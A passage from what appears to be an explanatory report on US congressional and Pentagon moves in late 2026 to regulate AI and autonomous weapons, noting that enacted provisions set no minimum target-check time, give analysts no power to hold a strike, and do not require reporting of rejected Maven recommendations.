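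Further rules were pending in late 2026. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel had approved measures on AI and autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's 2027 defence bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In early December, Pentagon officials still planned to work with Congress on powers for a similar command of their own, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional support as uncertain.

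None of the three enacted provisions sets a minimum time for checking a target or lets an analyst hold a strike. The yearly report covers weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so the Pentagon could comply fully without telling Congress how many of Maven's recommendations analysts rejected.
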